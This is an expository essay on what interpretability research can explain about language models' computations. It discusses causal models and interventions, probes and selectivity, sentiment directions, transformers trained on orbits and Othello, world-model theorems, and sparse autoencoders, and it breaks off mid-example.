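# What can be explained about large language models' computation without causal models

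## What would count as explaining what a language model computes?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Much of their work now concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers can record every number a model computes, and they can change any of those numbers mid-computation and see how the output changes. They disagree about how much each kind of evidence explains. Recordings show which internal patterns occur with which texts or answers. Claims about how a model works usually go further and describe causes and effects among its parts. Researchers haven't settled how much they can explain without committing to an account of those causes.

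A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. A sampling step picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at zero the most probable token is picked every time. Almost all current models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. The transformer gives each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and small feed-forward networks process each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running vector at each token the residual stream.

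An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes at some layer while processing an input, so activations change with every prompt. The weights, or parameters, stay the same across prompts and determine how each layer turns its input into its output. Large models have billions or even trillions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of attempts to guess the next word, making the right guess more likely.

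Engineers know a language model's architecture because they wrote it, but they don't know what structure training has put into it. Anyone with the weights and enough patience could work out the model's next-token probabilities with pencil and paper, but all these numbers, in Quanta Magazine's phrase, "don't add up to an explanation". A post from the Stanford AI Lab calls this something of a paradox, because the network is a closed, deterministic system whose every internal cause is on record, yet a person who goes through its operations still can't say whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

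Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, define opacity as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter for a person's purposes, so what is missing depends on who wants to know. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not led anyone to expect this. Researchers then looked inside the model and found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This one fact makes the mistake easy to explain, and to predict for other objects and labels. A printout of the weights would have contained the same information but wouldn't have helped anyone.

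### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on others, from which one can compute the effects of changing a variable. The Stanford AI Lab post has a convenient small one. Take a network that adds three numbers correctly, and suppose that it does so by way of a running total. Leaving the inputs aside, the model has three variables:

- S1, the sum of the first two inputs
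- w, a copy of the third input
- S2, the output, which is S1 + w

On the input [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4, w is 5 and the output is 9. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. Setting S1 to 9, its value on the input [4, 5, 6], changes the output to 14. The inputs 1 and 3 don't change, but the intervention overrides the rule that computes S1 from them and leaves every other rule in force.

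Setting a variable differs from observing it. Suppose that in every recorded input the third number, w, equals the sum of the first two, as in [1, 3, 4] or [4, 5, 9]. Whenever S1 is 9 in these records, the output is 18. But if we set S1 to 9 while the model is processing [1, 3, 4], the output is 13, because w is still 4. We could also use w to predict S1 perfectly in these records, even though w has no influence on S1.

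The running total is a hypothesis, because a network that added the last two numbers first would give the same sums. Causal abstraction is a theory for deciding whether a real network contains anything that behaves like S1, by comparing interventions on the small model with interventions on the network.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that one can write any algorithm as a causal model, and treats the network, with all its nodes and weights, as the low-level causal model. Anyone who has the weights therefore already has a causal model of the language model, in the literal sense. People lack a much smaller one, with variables such as "running total" or "sentiment", that still correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

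The variables in a causal model of a network are activations or groups of activations, not things in the world such as aspirin and headaches. Such a model is therefore separate from whatever the network has learned about causes in the world, even if the network correctly writes that aspirin relieves headaches. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what contents a network represents, such as causal information about real things or only facts about which words go together, from which parts of the network carry those contents. A researcher might trace exactly how a network produces the aspirin sentence and find only word statistics. A network might also represent accurately what drugs do without anyone knowing which activations are involved.

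### Why explanation might need interventions

The philosopher of science Salmon described a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. One can predict with perfect accuracy from his taking the pills that he won't become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, since he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out how the philosopher James Woodward and other interventionists account for such cases. In their view, C causes E if some possible intervention on C, affecting E only through C, would change E or its probability. To explain why E has the value it has, one needs a true generalisation about how E changes under such interventions, the actual value of C, and a way to work out how E would have differed had C been different. Woodward calls questions about how E would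 have differed "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Answering them separates relevant factors from irrelevant ones. The shape of a charged wire helps explain the electric field around it, but its colour doesn't, because repainting the wire wouldn't change the field.

Most work on the insides of language models takes over this outlook, often without saying so. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. Williams and colleagues connect it to the way philosophers of biology use "mechanism", for a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. A mechanism in this sense goes beyond a regularity, and what makes it worth having is that it indicates where one could step in to change the outcome. (Whether every good explanation has to be causal is a matter of dispute among philosophers.)

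By the interventionist standard, listing the arithmetic of one run is a poor explanation because it gives millions of numbers without showing which of them mattered. But Franklin-Hall and Weslake, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, object that if answering more what-if questions makes an explanation better, then the explanation at the most detailed level is always best. For a language model, that would be the full set of weights, which hasn't helped anyone understand what the model computes.

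Michael Strevens argues that an explanation should leave out every detail that makes no difference to whether the event occurs. An explanation of why a window broke, for example, doesn't need the exact path of each shard. Williams and colleagues add that mechanisms exist at many levels and that no level is uniquely entitled to be called the mechanism. A language model's weights determine the answer to any what-if question about individual activations, because one can change the activations and run the network again. But they don't determine what would have happened if the model had taken a review to be negative until someone specifies which activations, at which values, amount to taking it to be negative, and most of the difficulty in the field lies in specifying this.

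### Three questions about sentiment

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, sorts causal questions into three kinds: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes them as seeing, doing and imagining. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these three kinds to language models, writing h for the activations at some layer and y for the output. For a model judging whether a film review is positive or negative, the questions are as follows.

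- **Association.** Can one read the sentiment of the review from h? In symbols, does p(y | h) differ from p(y)?
- **Intervention.** Does changing h change the verdict, over some set of reviews? Here the quantity is p(y | do(h := h′)), where "do" marks that the experimenter has set h to the value h′.
- **Counterfactual.** The model has just called this particular review positive. Would it have called it negative if h had been h′?

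Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence for one kind of claim does not justify a claim of the next kind up, and they attribute much of the field's overstatement to researchers making this inference.

To answer the association question, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. Joshi and colleagues imagine one that predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy. This result would show that sentiment is decodable from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes sentiment or that the model uses what the probe found. The information might be present but unused, just as w could stand in for S1 in the rigged records. Or an earlier layer might track a different property that affects both the activations at layer 12 and the answer.

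Real figures are similar. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a single direction in activation space that separates positive text from negative text. They found it by five methods, using a few dozen adjectives in made-up film reviews. In GPT-2 small, an early and very small model, the resulting directions sorted ordinary web text into positive and negative with 78% to 89% accuracy. These figures count only the words with the most extreme values and take GPT-4's labels as correct.

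The same team also intervened on another model, Pythia-1.4b. They took pairs of phrases from real film reviews, one positive and one negative, and swapped only the part of the activation that lay along the sentiment direction, at a single layer. Using a direction optimised for this purpose flipped the model's classification in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction and 16.8% for the direction from an ordinary probe, the kind that had detected sentiment best in GPT-2 small. This shows that changing this direction, at this layer, on reviews like these, can change the output. It doesn't show whether other parts of the network could have the same effect, or whether anything similar would happen with other kinds of text.

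How accurately a property can be read from a model's activations is only loosely connected to how much the model uses what is read. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, read the sentiment of tweets from eight emotion directions in two Qwen2.5 models, with accuracies of 88.66% and 90.70%. Removing those directions altogether lowered the models' accuracy by more than nine percentage points, but it also disturbed the activations far more than removing random directions did. Once the team matched the size of the disturbance, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing random ones, and on film reviews no difference survived correction for multiple comparisons. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a similar mismatch across the layers of a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in gaps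 over repeated passes. In its sentiment experiments, the layers from which a probe read sentiment best were the least effective places to change it. Steering at layers 5 to 7 moved the share of positive texts by 74.2 percentage points, and the same steering at layers 9 to 11 moved it by 59.8.

A researcher can't tell from a flip rate of 53.5% whether the swap reversed the verdict on a particular review. According to Joshi and colleagues, going back to that review, making the swap and checking the verdict is not quite enough to find out. Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps: infer from the observed run whatever unrecorded factors shaped it, make the change, and recompute with those factors held fixed. They argue that activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on another input, carries out only the second step, and that counterfactual evidence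 is exceptionally hard to obtain.

This looks too strict for single activations. At temperature zero the network is a fixed function and the input is recorded, so there are no unrecorded factors to infer. A researcher can find out what the model would have answered for this same review if one activation had been different by changing that activation and running the model again.

When the temperature is above zero, the model samples its tokens randomly, and researchers disagree even about what it means to ask how it would have answered after a change. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes each step of a language model as two causal processes, one that produces the probabilities and one that samples a token from them. Suppose the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.7 and sampled it, and that rewording the review would lower the probability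 to 0.4, with "negative" the only alternative. Would the answer still have been "positive"? Beckers holds that the actual answer carries no information about the alternative run, so one runs the model on the new wording, and the chance is 0.4. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues instead keep the random noise of the sampling step the same in both runs. Noise that produced "positive" in the first run is more likely than fresh noise to produce it again, so the chance rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Beckers treats the choice of method as depending partly on purpose, and discusses only changed prompts. The same choice seems to arise for changed activations, since editing an activation also changes the probabilities and leaves the sampling step alone.

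The warning from Joshi and colleagues has more force when the counterfactual is about sentiment itself. "Had the model taken this review as negative" does not specify a value for any activation. If a researcher borrows the value from a negative review of another film, the swap may also bring in that film's subject or style, and the later layers may respond to a combination that no real input would produce. Rerunning the model shows exactly what verdict it gives with the borrowed numbers. That result supports a claim about sentiment only if the researcher has shown that the numbers represent sentiment and nothing else that affects the verdict, and even then the claim covers only this one review.

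Statisticians use the word "estimand" for the exact quantity that would answer a question, and naming it helps keep such claims apart. For the probe, the estimand is how well one can predict the label from the activations. For the swap, it is the average change in output over a stated set of reviews under a stated replacement. For the single review, it is the output of that one run with the replacement made and everything else held fixed. A sentence such as "layer 12 encodes sentiment" could refer to any of these. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, comparing what each method could establish with what verbs like "encodes" or "mediates" suggest. They judged that roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence supported, and attributed this to the young field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable results. Because few of the papers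 stated an estimand, the comparison relied on how a reader might understand the verb, which is not always what the writers meant.

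## What does successful prediction establish about a model's insides?

Interventions take effort and need access to the network, so people often infer how a language model works from its outputs alone. Some conclude that a model that predicts text or solves problems well must contain the grammar or physics that the task seems to require. Others conclude that a model works as a researcher's theory describes because the theory predicts the model's answers well. Both arguments infer a matching process from matching outputs, although the predictions come from the model in the first and from the theory in the second.

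Carl Hempel gave philosophers a reason to accept such arguments in the 1940s. He held that explaining an event and predicting it both mean deriving it from laws and particular facts, and that they differ only in timing. Salmon's birth control pills are one counterexample. A falling barometer is another, since anyone can use it to predict a storm but it doesn't explain the storm. Hempel later defended only the claim that every good explanation could have served as a prediction, and left the converse open.

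The statistician Galit Shmueli points out in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that when data are few or noisy, a statistical model that leaves out real causes can predict better than the true model. This happens when estimating many weak effects adds more error than ignoring them. Someone who always picks the best predictor may therefore pick the worse explanation.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* recounts a similar 2011 argument about language between Noam Chomsky and Peter Norvig, who was then at Google. Chomsky said that a statistical analysis of enough video from outside his office window would predict what happens next better than anyone in the physics department could, but he didn't count this as physics. Norvig answered that language is partly a matter of chance, so probabilistic models are the best tool for understanding how people process it. Neither of them was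 asking how a successful predictor works inside, and you don't need to know that to accept either view.

### Two programs for parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. One program can compute the parity of four bits by looking up the answer in a table with a row for each of the 16 possible strings. Another can keep a tally that starts at 0 and flips at each 1. On the input 1011, the tally goes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the table also gives 1. The programs agree on all 16 inputs, so a correct description of either one predicts all of the other's answers.

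Suppose the table program also keeps a tally, left over from an earlier version, that it never uses. Then even a recording of the tally looks the same in both programs, and an experimenter has to change something to tell them apart. If she flips the tally from 1 to 0 after the second bit of 1011, the tally program's count goes to 1 and then 0, so it answers 0, while the table program still answers 1.

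The programs also differ when the input has a fifth bit, because the table has no row for it. Adding 16 rows would restore the agreement, but the table doubles with every extra bit, and for 40 bits it needs about 1.1 trillion rows. If a program with a hundred million stored numbers gives correct answers on random strings of 40 bits, it can't be looking them all up. So behaviour plus a limit on size can rule out some ways a program might work inside, although here it rules out only one very crude program.

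This is a small example of underspecification, in which many different explanations fit the same observations equally well. Like the observer who watched the leftover tally, a researcher who bases a theory of a language model on readings from inside it, such as its attention patterns, can still be unable to tell which explanation is right.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps are normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns Pearl's three levels of question: association, intervention and counterfactual. For almost every causal model, another causal model gives all the same answers at a lower level but different answers at a higher one. A correlation between two variables, for instance, is the same whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both.

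"Almost every" has a technical sense here. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states the theorem, the exceptions have measure zero, which roughly means that a causal model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. The lowest step has no exceptions, because the observational facts never settle all the interventional ones, according to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021).

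The theorem is about people who have only observations, so it doesn't show that nobody can learn a neural network's causal structure. Anyone with a language model's weights already has its low-level causal model. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* also points out that in a fully deterministic model, such as a language model at temperature zero, the results of interventions determine the counterfactuals too.

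The theorem does apply to people who can study a model only through its inputs and outputs, such as outsiders when a company keeps the weights private. It also applies to people who have the weights but want to describe the model using high-level variables, such as a tally or the sentiment of a review. *Neural Causal Abstractions* proves a version for this second situation. Given a fixed rule for translating a detailed model's states into high-level states, almost every detailed model has a high-level model that matches all the translated observations but gets some interventions wrong. For example, a high-level model in which the leftover tally determines the answer fits every run of the table program, but it predicts the wrong answer when someone flips the tally.

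The theorem shows that anyone who infers a mechanism from predictions relies partly on extra assumptions. Researchers routinely use such assumptions to exclude rival models, for example by requiring a model to be simple or small enough to fit in the network. The theorem doesn't show that the rivals are equally plausible. Training also doesn't pick networks at random, so "almost every" gives no probability for any particular network.

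### A transformer trained on orbits

Some researchers have tested directly whether a network that predicts well has learned the mechanism behind its data. That mechanism is outside the network, but if the network had learned it, we would expect to find something corresponding to it inside. Planetary orbits suit these tests because physicists know the mechanism, and because orbits can be predicted well with or without knowing it. Kepler described the paths as ellipses, and Newton later derived the ellipses from gravity.

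Data can fail to determine even the force law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, describe an object that circles a fixed centre at distance 1 with speed 1. The pull could be gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, or a spring-like force, which grows in proportion to the distance. In suitable units both pulls equal 1 at distance 1, so they produce the same circle with the same timing, and even an endless recording without noise couldn't distinguish them. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 would distinguish them, because its initial inward acceleration would be 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring. Yuan and Liu prove that, for a suitably well-behaved class of candidate laws, a learner can recover the law to any accuracy exactly when, for every pair of candidates, some permitted experiment distinguishes the two.

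In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the transformer learned to predict the next position. On systems it hadn't seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The simulated orbits varied in shape and size, so the data ruled out a spring-like force. But the data fit both a network that computes forces and one that continues ellipses, because both produce the same paths, as with the two programs for parity.

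To find out what else the transformer had learned, the team fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on new tasks. A learner with only a few examples has to generalize from them, and the way it tends to do so is its inductive bias. A Newtonian learner would give similar answers for systems in similar states, where a state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the right answer was a simple function of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. They compared each copy's answers with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that received the state directly. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

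The team also tested whether the transformer could predict forces. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true force vectors in our own solar system, it predicted the others poorly. In a larger test, the team fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and had it predict the strength in new ones. They then ran symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on those predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). It recovered Newton's law every time when it was run on an oracle's predictions instead.

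Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the same fine-tuned network produced all five sets of answers, and a search that can use sines and cosines will find some odd formula for almost any set of bad predictions. So the formulas are good evidence that the answers don't follow Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that the network contains five other laws.

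They found a similar gap in the board game Othello. Their transformer's top choice of next move was legal 99.9% of the time. But in small new tasks it tended to treat two different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both, since predicting a legal move requires knowing only which moves are legal. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843, so these scores show no sign that training taught the network about the board. The test seems to have missed something the network had learned, though, because the trained network was right 95.6% of the time when working out which colour had more pieces, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Across several types of network, better scores did go with better results on such tasks.

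### What critics answered

The Algorithmic Bridge objects to the term "foundation model" for a network about four orders of magnitude smaller than the largest language models, since a much larger one might succeed where this one failed. Vafa and colleagues did test three leading language models of mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model orbits of 450 positions, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models had surely met Newton's law often in training, so the experiment shows how they handled unlabelled numbers, not whether they knew the law. Much more capable models have since replaced them.

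Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge the test was meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network, fitting only a linear probe to its activations. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the first probe's accuracy came partly from the network's own computation. In the deeper layers, fine-tuning had weakened the traces of speed and radius but not those of mass.

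They attribute the damage to narrow data, because every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the same mass. This is a good explanation for the test on our own solar system, which has only one star. It doesn't explain the search for a force law, for which Vafa and colleagues had fine-tuned on thousands of systems whose star masses varied tenfold.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame how positions were fed into the network. The original design cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the transformer had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, since a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of 0.86. A network can't work out distances, or a force that depends on them, without a good map of positions. So Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous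 coordinates, added noise to the training inputs to keep errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network received. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse.

| Past positions the network can see | Best fit for the force (R²) | Best fit for the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

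The networks looked Newtonian with a short context and Keplerian with a long one. The long-context networks also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force estimated from two. The networks that looked more like the physicists' explanation were therefore the worse predictors, which resembles Shmueli's point.

*Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* concludes that world models are not unique and that the transformer in the original experiment had learned Kepler's laws. But the evidence for Kepler's laws comes from the new networks, which were trained on data with a single planet, a single time interval and a star of fixed mass. Nobody has shown that the original network, with its blurred map of positions, computes ellipses.

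The two teams' measurements are closer than their conclusions. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.83, not far from the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found with long contexts. Both teams could partly read the force from a network that sees a long stretch of the orbit, and Vafa and colleagues found that such a network doesn't build on the force when it learns a new task from a few examples. These findings are compatible, but none of them comes from changing an activation and checking whether the predicted orbit changes, so we still don't know which quantities the network uses to predict orbits. Other researchers have done this kind of test on Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves, by changing its representation of the board.

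### When success implies a model of the world

In contrast to these critics' arguments, two theorems from Google DeepMind show that an agent that succeeds under enough different conditions must have learned a model of its surroundings, and that one can recover this model from the agent's choices.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision from partial information, such as a doctor judging a patient's risk from symptoms and medical history. The environment then changes through "local" interventions, which fix a variable, shift it by a constant or flip it, regardless of the other variables. The agent knows what changed but cannot retrain. If it still makes the best decision after every such change, and after every random mixture of them, then its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables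 that affect how well it does.

The proof uses the points where the agent's decision switches as the mixture of interventions varies. These points determine the environment's probabilities, including those of variables the agent never observes. An imperfect agent yields an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links. When the agent falls only slightly short of optimal, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, which is true of classification but not of playing a game. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, and it holds except in a set of cases of measure zero.

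This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, since an agent that copes with interventions provides interventional evidence about the world, while predicting well on one fixed source of data provides only observational evidence. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) similarly shows that, in the worst cases, training a system to predict observations need not make it competent about interventions.

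Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its probabilities don't change over time. Goals are chains of up to n subgoals. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. One can then estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

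√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method estimates a probability P by offering the agent two goals, of which it can pursue only one. The agent's choice shows which goal it has the better chance of achieving, and a series of such choices narrows down P. If the agent handles chains of 101 subgoals at half the best possible success rate, the method can estimate a P of 0.5 to within 0.1. The error bound gives no useful information for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that no method could give a useful bound for these agents, since even an optimal one may reveal nothing about P.

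In practice, no agent is good at everything. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and all of them failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly as 1/√n. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also considers agents that are better at some goals than others, and gives guarantees for individual transitions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the assumption that the agent sees everything. A language model in conversation is in a very different setting from a small environment with fixed probabilities, and it isn't clear how much of the bound would apply.

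Neither theorem shows where or how a network computes anything. The recovery methods use only the agent's choices, so they would work equally well on an agent that looked up every action in an enormous table of histories and goals. No entry in that table stands for P, and no step in the lookup computes it. The table contains P only in the sense that someone could work it out from enough of the entries. Real networks are far too small to hold such a table, so they must compress the information somehow. But the theorems don't require the compressed form to have a part for each probability. Richens and colleagues caution that they prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

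The theorems also conflict less with the orbit experiment than they seem to, because the two groups mean different things by "world model". Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate predictor of the environment's next state as a world model, so a transformer that predicts the next position almost perfectly nearly qualifies. Vafa and colleagues also require the network to rely on the state when it learns something new.

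### What success rules out

Success on a test establishes competence on cases like those in the test, and we can often quantify that competence. If a model answers 300 randomly drawn questions without a mistake, its error rate on questions drawn in the same way is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That bound may not hold for questions drawn in a different way. CLIP, for example, had passed its ordinary reliability tests, but it classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a label reading "iPod" stuck to it.

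Success also rules out every hypothesis about the inside that predicts something else. The orbit transformer did more than repeat each planet's last position, which is a decent guess over short intervals. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that strategy's. It can't have been replaying stored sequences either, because the test systems were new. Mistakes can rule out more than successes do, since rival hypotheses that agree on the right answers often disagree about the wrong ones. When Vafa and colleagues looked at the Othello networks' wrong boards, they noticed how often the legal moves were still right.

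Such tests cannot distinguish between hypotheses that make the same predictions. Correct answers on long strings rule out the parity table but not a program that works in pairs. Given 1011, such a program finds the parity of 10, which is 1, and of 11, which is 0, and combines them to get 1. It agrees with the running tally on strings of any length, so testing inputs and outputs cannot separate the two. But only the tally program ever holds the parity of the first three bits, so someone who can look inside the programs while they run can tell them apart.

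## What can be learned by reading activations without changing them?

Whoever wrote the tally program or the pairs program knows what each place in its memory holds. A language model's activations have no such labels, so nobody can tell by looking at a vector of them whether it contains the tense of a verb or the sentiment of a review. Without changing the model, researchers can train a probe to detect a property they have chosen. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into parts, and then work out what the parts mean.

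### How a probe works

To find out whether parts of speech can be predicted from a model's activations, a researcher runs the model on sentences whose words people have labelled as nouns, verbs and so on, and records the activation vector h at each word. A linear probe gives each label a score, a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the model's, until the correct labels get high probabilities. The probe's accuracy is the share of words it labels correctly in new sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained such a probe on about 40,000 sentences, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. It chose correctly among 45 parts of speech 97.2% of the time.

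A score like this doesn't show whether the probe computed the answer itself. While the pairs program processes 1011, its memory holds the parity of the first pair, which is 1, and the third bit, which is also 1. A flexible enough probe could learn to combine them to compute the parity of the first three bits, 0, which the program never computes. A linear probe couldn't, because no weighted sum of two bits separates the cases where they match from the cases where they differ.

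The network may also not use what the probe reads. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then probed for tense, using sentences in both tenses. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 82.9% of the time when the same type of network had trained on equally many sentences of mixed tense, so that tense could have been useful.

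Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors instead, accuracy in a related experiment fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A network that passes its word vectors along also passes along the information in them, whether or not the task requires it.

### Early remedies

Early remedies addressed the problem that a probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, "cat" might always be labelled a verb and "ran" a preposition. ELMo, the model they probed, could not have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined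 a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task and far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer made it much worse at memorising but barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first.

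Other researchers soon objected to details of control tasks, which test a probe on random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that these tasks are unlike language because they give a word the same label every time, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. It adds that the best possible model for a control task is one that only memorises. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that accuracy and simplicity can each be gamed when used alone, so researchers should weigh them together. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite.

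Researchers still use selectivity, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Some newer probes already have little capacity, because they use the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts as a direction and apply it to other data. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares the results of such probes with results from random labels and random directions.

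None of this shows whether the model uses the property. Ravichander and colleagues had kept the words that carried the property in the probe's training sentences out of its test sentences. The probe still identified the tense, which it couldn't have done by memorising words.

### The sparse autoencoder's objective

Unlike probes, which can only find properties that researchers chose to look for, sparse autoencoders don't need a list of properties in advance. They are based on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions because each feature is a direction and only a few features are active at a time.

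Let x be an activation vector. The autoencoder's encoder turns x into a longer list of strengths z₁, …, zₘ, most of them zero and none of them negative. Each feature j also has a direction dⱼ, a vector as long as x. The decoder adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths (and usually adds a constant vector too), which gives the reconstruction

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise the average, over many activations, of

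‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. If training minimized only this error, an autoencoder with more features than x has numbers could copy x. The sum of the strengths is the sparsity penalty, and every active feature adds to it. The constant λ sets the trade-off between the two terms, and a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Training usually holds every direction at length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

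In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The autoencoders rewrote vectors of 2,304 numbers using 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

### Why a low loss doesn't settle the features

Reconstruction error alone does not determine the features, as Joshi and colleagues show in a footnote. Suppose an encoder r and a decoder q reconstruct x as q(r(x)). For any invertible map a, we can apply a⁻¹ after encoding and a before decoding. The new pair produces q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))), which equals q(r(x)), so every reconstruction is the same, but the features are different. If one original feature stood for speech and another for music, each new feature can be a blend of the two.

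The sparsity penalty rules out many of these blends. Suppose speech has the direction (1, 0) and music has (0, 1), while the remixed features have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). All four directions have length 1, and both pairs reconstruct the activations below exactly.

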